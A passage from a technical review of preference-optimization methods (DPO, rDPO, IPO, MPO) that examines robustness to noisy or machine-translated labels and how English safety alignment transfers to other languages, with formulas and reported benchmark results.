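In the one direct experiment, DPO scored higher than RLHF when trained on noisy labels. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, trained GPT-2 Large to complete film reviews in a positive tone, using 10,000 preference pairs with 40% of the labels flipped. A sentiment classifier gave DPO's completions an average score of 0.88, compared with 0.78 for RLHF with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm. With clean labels, both reached 0.99. This is one small English task, and the two methods followed different training schedules, so it doesn't settle which is more robust. But it is evidence against assuming that a separate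 reward model always gives better protection.

### Repairs to the loss

Several methods keep the noisy labels and change the loss. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the ordinary DPO loss on a pair as labelled, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{swap}}$ the loss on the same pair with the two answers exchanged.

Label smoothing mixes the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L} + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{swap}}$$

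Mitchell named the DPO version conservative DPO (cDPO) in 2023, and other researchers have used the same loss to train reward models. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, no single pair can push the lead of its preferred answer beyond 1.39, which limits memorisation. However, smoothing adds uncertainty to labels that are already unreliable, without correcting the flipped ones. When $\varepsilon$ equals the true flip rate, the effective rate is $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$. A true rate of 20% therefore becomes 32%, and 40% becomes 48%, which makes the labels close to useless.

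Robust DPO (rDPO), the method that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues propose, subtracts the swapped loss instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L} - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{swap}}}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

To see why this works, average it over the possible flips of one pair. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the label is correct and the formula applies as written. With probability $\varepsilon$ the label has flipped, and $\mathcal{L}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{swap}}$ change places. The loss for the wrong order then appears once with weight $-\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ and once with $+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, so it cancels. The loss for the correct order has total weight

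$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon} = 1$$

On average, then, the rDPO loss on noisy labels equals the DPO loss on clean ones.

The correction is right only on average. It adds the constant $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to the strength of every push, including those from flipped pairs. At a lead of 2 with 20% flips, a correct pair now pushes up with strength 0.45 instead of 0.12, while a flipped pair pushes down with 1.21 instead of 0.88. With four correct pairs for each flipped one, the average upward push is 0.12, the same as DPO with clean data. Because flipped pairs also push harder, the method needs enough similar, correctly labelled pairs to outweigh them.

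The rDPO loss on a single pair also has no lower bound. As the lead grows, $\mathcal{L}$ approaches zero, while $\mathcal{L}_{\text{swap}}$, which rDPO subtracts, keeps growing. A large model that can memorise every pair could therefore keep lowering its loss indefinitely, so early stopping or some other constraint matters even more than with DPO.

Identity preference optimization (IPO), from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, sets a finite target:

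$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, IPO's target is 5. The model could reach it by making the preferred answer about 12 times more likely than before and the dispreferred one about 12 times less likely. Going further raises the loss, so even a unanimous preference can't drive an answer's probability to zero. Label flips at rate $\varepsilon$ multiply the average target by $1-2\varepsilon$, which lowers it from 5 to 3 at a 20% flip rate. But IPO treats flipped and correct labels the same way, so a flipped pair that appears once still has a target of 5 in the wrong direction.

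IPO constrains only the answers that appear in the preference data. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) gives an example with three possible answers and comparisons of only two. The loss fixes the ratio between the probabilities of those two but does not limit the probability of the third, so the trained model can be arbitrarily bad.

In the film-review experiment with 40% flips, the average scores after training were:

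| Training | Direct (DPO or IPO) | Reward model and PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary loss, noisy labels | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Label smoothing, noisy labels | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| rDPO's correction, noisy labels | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| IPO, noisy labels | 0.82 | – |

Smoothing lowered DPO's score, as expected from the effective flip rate of 48%, but it also raised PPO's score, which the flip rate doesn't explain. IPO did worse than plain DPO, so using a bounded target doesn't replace correcting for label noise.

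Ray Chowdhury and colleagues also tested HH-RLHF without adding flips, since its labels are already noisy. They got the best results by assuming that 10% of the labels were flipped, out of four rates they tried. With Llama 2 7B, rDPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for cDPO.

Tests on safety data are less favourable to rDPO. *CompassDPO* (2026) flipped up to 30% of the labels in a 30,000-pair version of PKU-SafeRLHF. Plain DPO was highly sensitive to the flips. cDPO and rDPO declined more slowly, but still lost noticeable performance at the higher flip rates. Dr. DPO, which weights each pair by its apparent reliability, did best among the existing methods. The paper's own method did better still, but new methods usually do in the papers that introduce them. The rDPO result is more informative because the flips were uniformly random,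 which is the kind of noise rDPO is meant to correct.

### What rDPO guarantees

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove a limit on how far an rDPO model falls short of the best possible one in average true reward. With good coverage, the shortfall is at most of the order

$$\frac{\sqrt{\kappa}}{\gamma\,\beta\,(1-2\varepsilon)}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs and $d$ is the number of trainable parameters. $\kappa$ measures how poorly the starting model's answers cover the possibilities, and $\gamma$ is a lower bound on the slope of the logistic function over the range in use.

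If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the preference labels are flipped, rDPO needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs to reach the same bound as DPO with clean labels. That means 1.6 times as many at 10% flips, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%.

The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The Bradley-Terry model describes the true preferences.
- Every label flips independently with the same probability, below one half, and the developer knows this probability. In practice, developers have to tune it.
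- The model is log-linear, so training adjusts only the weights on a fixed set of features, and these weights stay within a limit.
- The answers come from the starting model and cover the whole feature space.
- The prompts and answers are correct, and only their labels can be wrong.

Language models are not log-linear. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues also give a bound on the parameter error for neural networks, but it contains terms that don't disappear as the dataset grows.

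Without full coverage, the original bound contains a term that shrinks only with the fourth root of $n$, so halving it takes 16 times as many pairs. Zhou and colleagues prove a square-root rate, which reduces this to four times as many. They also consider an adversary who inspects the data and chooses a share $\alpha$ of the labels to corrupt. Their bound for rDPO then includes an error of order $\sqrt{\alpha}$ that remains however many pairs the developer collects. Errors from translation software follow patterns, though they aren't adversarial, so the guarantee for independent flips may not apply.

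### How judges err in other languages

Automatic judges are the source of label noise that researchers can most easily measure. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda et al., 2024) used Google Translate to put an English test for reward models into 23 languages, then checked how often about 25 models still chose the right answer. General language models acting as judges were on average 3 percentage points less accurate than in English, while dedicated reward models and DPO-trained models used as reward models lost more than 8 points. On the safety questions, nine of the top ten models lost between 3 and 12 points, while Llama 3 70B gained about 3.

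Average accuracy can hide large differences between languages. Tülu 2 13B, a DPO-trained model, scored 73.6% in German but only 57.5% in Persian, while GPT-4 Turbo ranged only from 81.9% in Persian to 85.2% in French. If Tülu's mistakes were random label flips, rDPO's data factor would be about 4.5 in German and 44 in Persian. The test contains deliberately hard pairs, so judges would probably make fewer errors on an ordinary safety dataset. Newer judges are probably more accurate too.

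Every model also sometimes chose a different answer when an item was translated from English. For general-purpose judges, this was most common in open-ended chat and less common on safety questions.

Gureja and colleagues report that better translation raises the accuracy of reward models, so part of the drop in accuracy outside English comes from the translation rather than the reward models. Their human reviewers also removed items whose prompts contained several translation errors or English-specific concepts. A developer who skips that step would likely see a larger drop. The test doesn't include Swahili or Javanese, where translation is likely to be worse.

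Translating answers back into English before scoring them doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) describes the resulting scores as unreliable, and the non-English languages it studied were Spanish, Russian, German and French, which all have plenty of training text.

### Why translation noise breaks the guarantee

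The uneven flip rate is the easiest failure to calculate. If a developer sets rDPO to $\varepsilon$ but the true rate in some language is $\rho$, the average loss is

$$\frac{(1-\rho-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + (\rho-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean, swap}}}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

where both losses refer to the correct label. Take a dataset that is half English with no flips and half Swahili with 30%, and set $\varepsilon$ to the average, 15%. In Swahili, the weights are 0.79 and 0.21, as if 21% of the labels were still wrong. In English, they are 1.21 and −0.21, so the correction goes too far. Even if only 90% of people prefer the safe answer, the model would have to assign that preference a probability of 1.07 to minimise the loss. No finite lead does that, and training would keep pushing it upwards. The correction therefore leaves Swahili noisy and makes English overconfident.

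Estimating a separate flip rate for each language would help, but errors also vary within a language. A translator is more likely to mistranslate slang for drugs than a question about passwords. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) derives losses for RLHF and DPO that let the flip rate vary by preference pair. The developer then has to estimate many rates instead of one, and reliable labels for this are scarce in the languages with the most noise.

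Label errors are also not independent. If someone mislabels an English pair and a developer translates it into six languages, all seven copies carry the same mistake. Seven hundred pairs made this way from 100 English ones contain only 100 independent labels, so random errors average out much more slowly than they would across 700 independently labeled pairs.

Text damaged in translation is harder to repair than a flipped preference label. When a label is flipped, both answers are still intact and swapping them restores the correct pair, so subtracting the swapped loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{swap}}$ from the original loss $\mathcal{L}$ can cancel the error. When both answers are garbled, swapping them produces another garbled pair. No weighting of the two losses can recover the sentence a competent translator would have written, because that sentence appears in neither of them.

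The label may even be correct by the developer's standards. A preference pair built on the first section's Bengali mistranslation, which asks about warming up a car, would train the model to refuse a harmless question. If the Wi-Fi refusal loses its negation, DPO raises the probability of "I can help you with that" as a reply to a request the model should decline. A developer who sets the flip rate to zero because nobody mislabelled anything would get plain DPO, which has no noise correction.

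Translation could also lead the model to prefer short or fluent text without learning much about safety. Refusals are often short and formulaic, so they may come through translation intact, while long unsafe answers have more room for errors. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tests a related problem in English by flipping labels according to length, so that shorter answers appear better. Its method, which gives less weight to pairs whose ranking is fragile, did better than dedicated noise-robust methods under both random and length-dependent flips. However, these tests changed only the labels and left the text intact.

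There is less evidence on poor text than on flipped labels. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* argues that DPO has some built-in resistance to low-quality text, which depends on $\beta$. Its film-review experiment added low-quality completions to the supervised fine-tuning data and left the preference data unchanged. DPO then earned clearly lower rewards, but the difference disappeared when the model moved far from its starting point. Supervised fine-tuning on badly translated answers could weaken later preference training in the same way, even when every preference pair is clean.

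## Transferring English preferences to other languages

Much of the noise described in the last section comes from translating preference pairs, or from judging answers in a language the judge handles badly. A developer can avoid translation noise by leaving the pairs in English. The developer can train the language model directly on the English pairs, in the hope that the effect spreads to other languages, or use them to train a reward model that scores answers in the target language. A third option is to calculate scores from a language model already trained with DPO on English pairs.

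### An early success with toxicity

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, ran DPO on 24,576 English prompts, each with a non-toxic continuation marked preferred and a toxic one marked dispreferred. They then tested the models in 17 languages on RTP-LX, a benchmark of about 1,000 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. The models wrote 25 short continuations of each prompt, and an automatic scorer called Perspective API rated them. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 was toxic, in per cent, averaged over the languages:

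| Model | Before | After English DPO |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8 | 3.9 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6 | 6.3 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2 | 14.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2 | 20.1 |
| Aya 23 8B | 56.8 | 23.2 |

The two smallest models improved most. Li and colleagues think this is because they updated every parameter in those two, but less than 2% in the others. The text became somewhat less fluent by an automatic measure, and the larger models' continuations became less varied.

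To explain the transfer, the team identified 36 units in mGPT that promote toxic words in several languages at once. English DPO made these units less active in all 17 languages. Toxicity fell more in languages where mGPT represented sentences similarly to their English translations. Across languages, the accuracy of matching translated sentences by their representations had a correlation of 0.73 with the fall in toxicity. Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which also had the least text in mGPT's pre-training data. Perspective API covers no low-resource languages, so the experiment couldn't include any, but the correlation suggests that transfer to them would be weaker.

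None of this involved refusing a request. Li and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work on malicious instructions, which found little transfer from English.

### Refusals in twelve European languages

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested this more directly in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. They built RefusEU, a dataset of preference pairs in 12 European languages in which the preferred answer is always a refusal. Language models wrote the harmful requests directly in each language, using the same 14 harm categories and 10 styles, so the dataset covers the same harms in every language and no finished requests had to be translated.

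The team ran DPO on versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B from which other developers had removed the refusals beforehand. The English-only training set had 2,889 pairs, and the full set had the same number in each of the 12 languages. Two further sets left out either English or the six languages with less training text (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian), which the paper calls low-resource. The test used 1,400 new requests per language. ASR in per cent was:

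| Training data | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English only | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six high-resource languages | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All except English | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All 12 languages | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

English-only training was not enough for the 70B model. It left an ASR of 19.8% in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak, compared with 1.5% and 0.7% after training on all 12 languages. Meta's original 70B model, with its refusals intact, averaged 4.4% in the low-resource group, so English-only DPO didn't restore the model's original level of safety.

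For the 8B model, by contrast, English-only training gave an average ASR of 2.5% across all languages, while the 12-language set gave 3.5%, the highest of the four. NASK, the Polish research institute where two of the researchers work, states on the project's web page that the 12-language set gave the lowest average for both model sizes, but the paper's figures support this only for the 70B model.

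Part of the 8B model's apparent success probably comes from answering in English. After English-only training, it replied in the language of the request only about half the time in the low-resource group, and 23% of the time in Slovak. The 70B model almost always used the right language. An English refusal of a Slovak request counts as safe in the ASR, but the model may have learned to switch to English and refuse without learning to refuse in Slovak. Krasnodębska and colleagues also report that making smaller models keep to the user's language can make them less safe.

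The English-only set is also one-twelfth the size of the full one, and the team made three passes through each, so the 70B model saw far fewer examples in the English-only run. This could partly explain its weaker results. A run with 34,668 English pairs would separate the effect of the amount of data from the effect of language, but the study doesn't include one.

The study controls for the amount of data at 8B by training a separate model on each language with 2,889 pairs. English was the best single training language, with an average ASR of 2.5% across all 12 languages. French came next at 3.5%, while Lithuanian averaged 15.1% and Latvian 20.8%. In seven of the other 11 languages, English training gave a lower ASR than training in the language itself. In Latvian, for example, ASR was 6.2% after English training and 8.1% after Latvian training.

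These runs give only weak support for the paper's conclusion that safety transfers better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech. The attack success rate in Polish was 3.9% after training on Czech, but 2.3% after training on French and 2.0% after training on English.

The English preference pairs may have been better than those in some other languages. When a researcher checked 100 machine-translated examples from each language, every preferred answer was a safe refusal, but the share of dispreferred answers that were dangerous varied. It was 93 of 100 in English and 96 in Polish, but only 57 in German and 63 in both French and Latvian. Many German pairs therefore contrast a refusal with a harmless answer, which gives DPO little to learn about safety.

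RefusEU also contains no harmless requests, so a model could lower its ASR by becoming less helpful in general. The team asked each model to do 50 harmless tasks per language, such as rephrasing a sentence, and a second model graded the answers from 1 to 5. In the low-resource group, the 8B model's correctness score fell from 2.1 to 1.1 after English-only training. That would be a serious loss, but the grades need checking because, for one of the 8B training sets, the paper gives identical fluency and correctness scores in all six high-resource languages, which looks like a copying error. Scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test hardly changed.

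### Mixed results in Italian

Plenty of training text doesn't guarantee transfer either. In *AI Safety Lost in Translation*, Wu and Brandao (2026) tested small models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families and found that most were less safe in Italian than in English. They compared supervised fine-tuning on English safety data alone with fine-tuning on English and Italian data together. English-only training sometimes failed to improve safety in Italian, and it made some models worse. Adding Italian data didn't reliably solve the problem, and training on both languages repeatedly did worse than other measures. Changing the prompt generally helped.

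Because the study used supervised fine-tuning, it doesn't show what English preference pairs would have done. Fine-tuning may itself have been part of the problem. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) trained models from the same three families on harmless data in nine languages and found uneven effects on safety. A model that already refuses well can lose some of that ability during any further training. The RefusEU models refused almost nothing before DPO, which may be why English-only DPO lowered their Italian ASR from about 65% to between 3% and 4%.

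### Why the conclusions differ

The optimistic and sceptical studies differ more in their conclusions than in their measurements. In the low-resource European languages, English-only DPO cut the 70B model's ASR from 68.7% to 9.1%, a larger proportional drop than the one from 64.2% to 20.1% that Li and colleagues found in Llama 3. The two measures aren't equivalent, since one toxic continuation in 25 was enough to count against a model in the toxicity study. The studies also used different baselines. Li and colleagues compared each model with itself before training and so treated a large drop as a success, whereas Krasnodębska and colleagues treated the remaining 9.1% as a shortfall because they compared English-only training with training in all 12 languages.

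How well English-only training works depends on the task too. Krasnodębska and colleagues also tested their 8B models on RTP-LX, the benchmark from the toxicity study. English-only training did best, lowering the rate of harmful responses from 18.1% to 1.0%, compared with 2.2% for the 12-language set. Toxic text often contains recognisable words, and a model can avoid it by making those words less likely. A request for help with fraud may contain no offensive words, so the model has to identify what the user wants and then refuse, ideally in the user's language.

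Finally, Slovenian and Latvian have far more digital text than the languages where safety is weakest. In Swahili, for instance, Bu and colleagues' English-only DPO barely helped. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) offers correlational evidence for a possible reason. Inside the models it examined, harmful prompts in low-resource languages were only weakly connected to the English representations of harm.

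English-only DPO requires so few resources that it is worth trying before collecting more data. But its results need to be checked separately in each language, counting both unsafe replies and replies in the wrong language.

### Reusing an English reward model

RLHF uses preference pairs only to fit the reward model, so the answers that this model scores afterwards can be in a different language. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, tested this in four steps:

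1. Fine-tune a multilingual model on ordinary example answers in the target language, such as Spanish.
2. Fit a reward model to human judgments in a source language, such as English.
3. Let the Spanish model write Spanish answers, and score them with the English reward model.
4. Use the scores for reinforcement learning, or generate several answers to each prompt and keep the one with the highest score.

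Best-of-n keeps the answer that the reward model scores highest and leaves the language model unchanged. Whether or not the developer changes the language model, they need Spanish prompts and example answers, but no Spanish preferences. The reward model must still be able to process Spanish, which it can do only because its underlying model was pre-trained on Spanish text.

The experiments covered summaries in six languages and open-ended conversation in three. For summaries, people compared the output of the model after reinforcement learning with its output before. They preferred the later version in these percentages of cases:

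| Language of the reward model | English summaries | Spanish summaries |
|---|---|---|
| German | 64.4 | 64.2 |
| English | 61.4 | 65.9 |
| Spanish | 58.7 | 62.7 |
| Russian | 61.9 | 60.6 |
| Turkish | 63.3 | 64.9 |
| Vietnamese | 66.2 | 64.7 |

Every reward model beat 50%, the level that would mean no improvement. English summaries scored highest when the reward model was trained on Vietnamese judgments, and five of the six reward models in the Spanish column are within four points of one another. With 250 comparisons per figure, the margin of error is about six points either way, so the human votes show that transfer works but are too few to identify the best source language.

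In conversation, the human evidence is weaker. The Spanish answers that the English reward model had picked won only 52% of the human comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance with a sample of 100. PaLM 2-L, a large language model used as an automatic judge, preferred them 65% of the time.

The automatic judge made many more comparisons of summaries. In its evaluations, the English reward model did better than the native one in all five other languages when choosing among 64 candidates. In Russian, the summaries chosen by the English reward model won 70.7% of comparisons with the starting model's, while those chosen by the Russian reward model won 63.6%. In Turkish, the figures were 67.2% and 60.4%.

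It is surprising that a reward model trained in another language does better, especially since the native reward models were usually more accurate at predicting held-out human ratings. Wu and colleagues favour the explanation that native reward models are easier to exploit. Suppose that the Turkish judgments happen to favour summaries containing a certain Turkish phrase. A Turkish reward model may learn to reward the phrase itself, and the summariser can then raise its score by repeating it. An English reward model has not learned to reward that phrase, and any English phrases it wrongly rewards rarely appear in Turkish summaries.

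To test this, the researchers measured how well the words in a summary predict its score, ignoring their order. The words explained 65% of the variation in scores when reward models scored their own language and 63% when they scored another. The difference is in the expected direction but very small.

The English reward model for summaries had about 14,000 training ratings, while each of the others had 7,700 to 8,700. This difference could also explain why English was such a good source, but not why the Vietnamese reward model succeeded with English summaries.

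Translating the ratings before training the reward model did not improve results. Wu and colleagues machine-translated each set of ratings into every other language and trained new reward models on the translations. Across 30 language pairs, the win rate averaged 57.5% with these reward models and 58.8% with those trained on the untranslated ratings. The difference is small, but direct transfer also requires fewer reward models, since the same one can be used for every target language.

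Replacing the target-language example answers with translations was riskier. Models trained on translated English examples and then with reinforcement learning still beat the ordinary fine-tuned model in Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, but the German model won only 29% of comparisons. Good example answers might therefore be more necessary than preferences for a low-resource language.

*Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* notes that Hong and colleagues (2024) also found that English reward models transfer to other languages. But results for summaries may not hold for safety, and all the languages Wu and colleagues studied have a fair amount of text. Reward models also lost accuracy outside English in the last section, which is a reason to expect more errors in a language like Swahili.

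### Scores from the aligned model itself

A model that has been through English DPO already contains a reward model of sorts, because the first section's reward formula can rank answers to the same prompt by their probabilities before and after training. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* uses this to score answers in other languages:

$$R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x_{\text{en}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x_{\text{en}})} - \alpha\,|y|$$

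Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model after English DPO and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before it. The answer $y$ is in the target language, but $x_{\text{en}}$ is the English version of the prompt, with an added instruction to reply only in the target language. Using the English prompt keeps the calculation closer to the data the model learned its preferences from. The last term subtracts a small amount $\alpha$ for each token in the answer, because preference training tends to favour long answers.

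Take the Wi-Fi request again. Suppose that the model has written three answers in Swahili, and that $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.005$. The numbers are invented:

| Swahili answer | Tokens | Log-probability after DPO | Log-probability before | $\beta$ × difference | Length penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short refusal that suggests asking the neighbour | 24 | −24 | −32 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.68 |
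| Long refusal with a lecture on the law | 120 | −95 | −105 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Tip about common passwords | 20 | −19 | −16 | −0.30 | 0.10 | −0.40 |

The short refusal scores highest and becomes the preferred answer, while the tip scores lowest and becomes the dispreferred one. Without the length penalty, the lecture would have scored highest. The tip is still the most likely of the three answers after DPO, about 150 times more likely than the short refusal, but it scores lowest because English training made it less likely than before. The score can therefore reveal a preference that the model has learned but doesn't yet follow in Swahili.

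The method adds the new pair and its Swahili prompt to the training data, then trains the model again using DPO with an extra term that directly raises the probability of preferred answers. The researchers translated 3,000 English prompts into Spanish, Russian, German and French with Google Translate, sampled ten answers to each prompt, and repeated the whole cycle twice. The method needs translated prompts but no external answers. It creates preference pairs in every language, but these aren't parallel because the model writes its answers in each language separately. It also needs a copy of the model from before DPO, which companies don't always release.

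The two rounds raised the average win rate of a version of Llama 3 8B on a multilingual instruction-following test by 12.7%. Correcting for answer length reduced the gain to 6.0%, so longer answers seem to account for a good part of the original improvement. The researchers also tried Bengali, Swahili and Thai, and report that the method carries over to lower-resource languages.

The new labels are noisy. The researchers asked GPT-4o to judge 100 of the pairs in each language, and it agreed with the labels 71% of the time in English, 61% in Spanish and 66% on average. If every disagreement were a random label flip, rDPO would need about ten times as many pairs as DPO with clean labels. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because GPT-4o also makes mistakes and some of the disagreement is difference of opinion. People judging summaries and conversations agree with one another only about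 63% to 67% of the time, according to figures that Wu and colleagues collected. Safety judgments should be more clear-cut, but nobody measured how accurate the scores are on safety.

### Choosing pairs by agreement with English

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) object in *CM-Align* that a model aligned mainly in English may give inaccurate scores when the prompt is in English and the answer is in another language. They also criticise methods that treat all of the model's English answers as a good standard. One of these, LIDR, always ranks a translated English answer above the model's original answer in the target language, even if the English answer was poor or the translation clumsy.

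*CM-Align* chooses the English standard more carefully. The model first writes 30 answers to each prompt in every language. From the English ones, the developer picks the answer $y^*_{\text{en}}$ that agrees best with the other 29, on the theory that the most typical answer is usually more reliable. The answers in target language $L$ then form a pair according to how closely they match it:

$$y_w = \arg\max_{y \in Y_L} \mathrm{sim}(y, y^*_{\text{en}}), \qquad y_l = \arg\min_{y \in Y_L} \mathrm{sim}(y, y^*_{\text{en}})$$

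$Y_L$ is the set of 30 answers in that language. The similarity measure depends on the task. For mathematics, it checks whether the final numbers match, and for programming, it compares the code. For general instructions, a separate multilingual model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the measure compares the lists. The developer discards prompts where the answers don't differ enough to form a pair.

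When solutions to the training problems were known, this raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B on school mathematics from 58.8% to 65.8%, averaged over ten languages, compared with 62.6% for fine-tuning on translated solutions. It also raised accuracy in Swahili, which wasn't among the training languages, from 51.2% to 58.4%. These gains are useful, but mathematics problems have right answers that are the same in every language and easy to extract.

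Like implicit rewarding, *CM-Align* has been tested more on general quality and skill than on safety. Refusals pose a problem that arithmetic doesn't, because a general measure of similarity may not separate "I can help you with that" from "I can't help you with that", which share almost all their words. The method also relies on the model usually behaving safely in English. If the model complies with a harmful request in most of its 30 English answers, the typical answer is unsafe, and the method will teach the model to match it in other languages.

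Both methods are also limited to answers the model already writes in the target language. If it refuses a request in Swahili one time in ten, a sample of ten answers has a 65% chance of including a refusal, and a sample of 30 has a 96% chance. If it refuses one time in a hundred, the chances drop to 10% and 26%. When the sample contains no refusal, an unsafe answer becomes the preferred one, and DPO makes the model more likely to produce it.

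## Matching the English reward gap

Multilingual reward gap optimization (MPO), which Zhao and colleagues presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL in 2025, uses training data that include a translated refusal for every prompt. Unlike implicit rewarding and *CM-Align*, it therefore doesn't need a model that already refuses in the target language. Like DPO, it makes the safe translation more likely relative to the unsafe one, but only until the model prefers the safe translation as strongly as it already preferred the safe answer to the same item in English.

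MPO's loss uses both safe and unsafe answers in each target language, although *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* describes MPO as an alternative to collecting them.

### The length-averaged reward gap

MPO measures the model's preference by the reward gap:

$$\mathrm{RG} = \frac{1}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w\mid x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l\mid x)$$

$|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, so each term is the average log-probability per token. Zhao and colleagues took this measure from *SimPO* (2024), a variant of DPO that needs no reference model.

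Suppose a Swahili refusal has 24 tokens and a log-probability of −24, while an unsafe answer has 60 tokens and a log-probability of −75. The averages per token are −1.00 and −1.25, so the reward gap is 0.25. A typical token of the refusal is about 1.3 times as likely as a typical token of the unsafe answer. Without averaging, the difference would be 51, mostly because the unsafe answer is longer. If the unsafe answer had 24 tokens and still averaged −1.25, the difference would be 6.

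Zhao and colleagues measured the gap on 100 items from PKU-SafeRLHF and their translations, then asked the models the same questions to find the ASR:

| Model | Measure | English | Chinese | Arabic | Korean | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reward gap | 1.58 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| | ASR (%) | 9 | 22 | 15 | 50 | 55 | 57 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Reward gap | 2.32 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
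| | ASR (%) | 0 | 9 | 4 | 14 | 24 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Reward gap | 1.87 | 1.81 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| | ASR (%) | 13 | 9 | 20 | 21 | 69 | 98 |

Llama's English gap of 1.58 means that a typical token of the safe answer is almost five times as likely as one of the unsafe answer. In Swahili, it is only 5% more likely.

Within each model, a larger reward gap generally goes with a lower ASR. Gemma's six languages follow this order exactly. In Llama, Bengali and Swahili are reversed, but only by two items in 100. Qwen has a similarly small reversal between English and Chinese, and a large one between Bengali and Swahili. Its gap is slightly larger in Swahili than in Bengali, yet its ASR is 98% in Swahili and 69% in Bengali. Zhao and colleagues report that Qwen often gives irrelevant replies in both languages, and their scoring counts these as successful attacks.

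The reward gap is less useful for comparing models. Qwen in Korean and Gemma in Chinese both have a gap of 0.69, but their attack success rates are 21% and 9%.

Results from six languages per model also can't show that widening the gap makes a model safer. A model's poor command of Swahili, for example, could cause both a small gap and a high ASR. The gap depends on two answers that the researchers supplied, so a model could rank the supplied refusal above the supplied unsafe answer and still write a different unsafe answer, which would count toward the ASR.

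The wording of the answers may also exaggerate the difference between languages. In MPO's training set, the English refusal is the model's own output, so the model naturally assigns its wording a high probability, while the Swahili refusal comes from Google Translate. Llama's average English gap in the training set is also 1.58, so the table probably uses similar pairs.

The pattern disappears under DPO's measure, which sums log-probabilities over tokens and subtracts those under a reference model. By this measure, Llama's reward gap is 27.0 in English and 32.2 in Bengali, although Llama is far less safe in Bengali. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the lack of length averaging and an unsuitable reference model. They had to use the pre-trained models as references because the companies don't release the fine-tuned versions from just before preference training.

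### The two loss terms

The first term of MPO's loss compares the gap in the target language $t$ with the gap in the dominant language $d$:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\beta\,\mathrm{RG}^t - \mathrm{RG}^d\big)^2\Big]$$

The model being trained supplies $\mathrm{RG}^t$, which changes with every update. A frozen copy of the original model supplies $\mathrm{RG}^d$, so the target for each item stays fixed.

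In this loss, $\beta$ only rescales the target-language gap, so the loss is zero when $\mathrm{RG}^t = \mathrm{RG}^d/\beta$. Zhao and colleagues used $\beta = 1$ for Llama, so its target-language gap has to match the English gap. They used 1.5 for Gemma and Qwen, whose target-language gaps only have to reach two-thirds of the English gap. For Gemma, that would lower the average target from 2.32 to about 1.55.

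The second term keeps the model's processing of English prompts close to the original:

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big\|\,h^d - h^d_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\big\|^2\Big]$$

The vector $h^d$ represents an English prompt inside the model at the prompt's last token, and $h^d_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the corresponding vector from the frozen copy. The term grows as the two vectors move apart. It replaces the KL penalty of RLHF, which acts on the model's output probabilities. Zhao and colleagues chose it because earlier research had found internal representations more effective for controlling behaviour. The full loss is $\mathcal{L}_1 + \mathcal{L}_2$.

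### One update in Swahili

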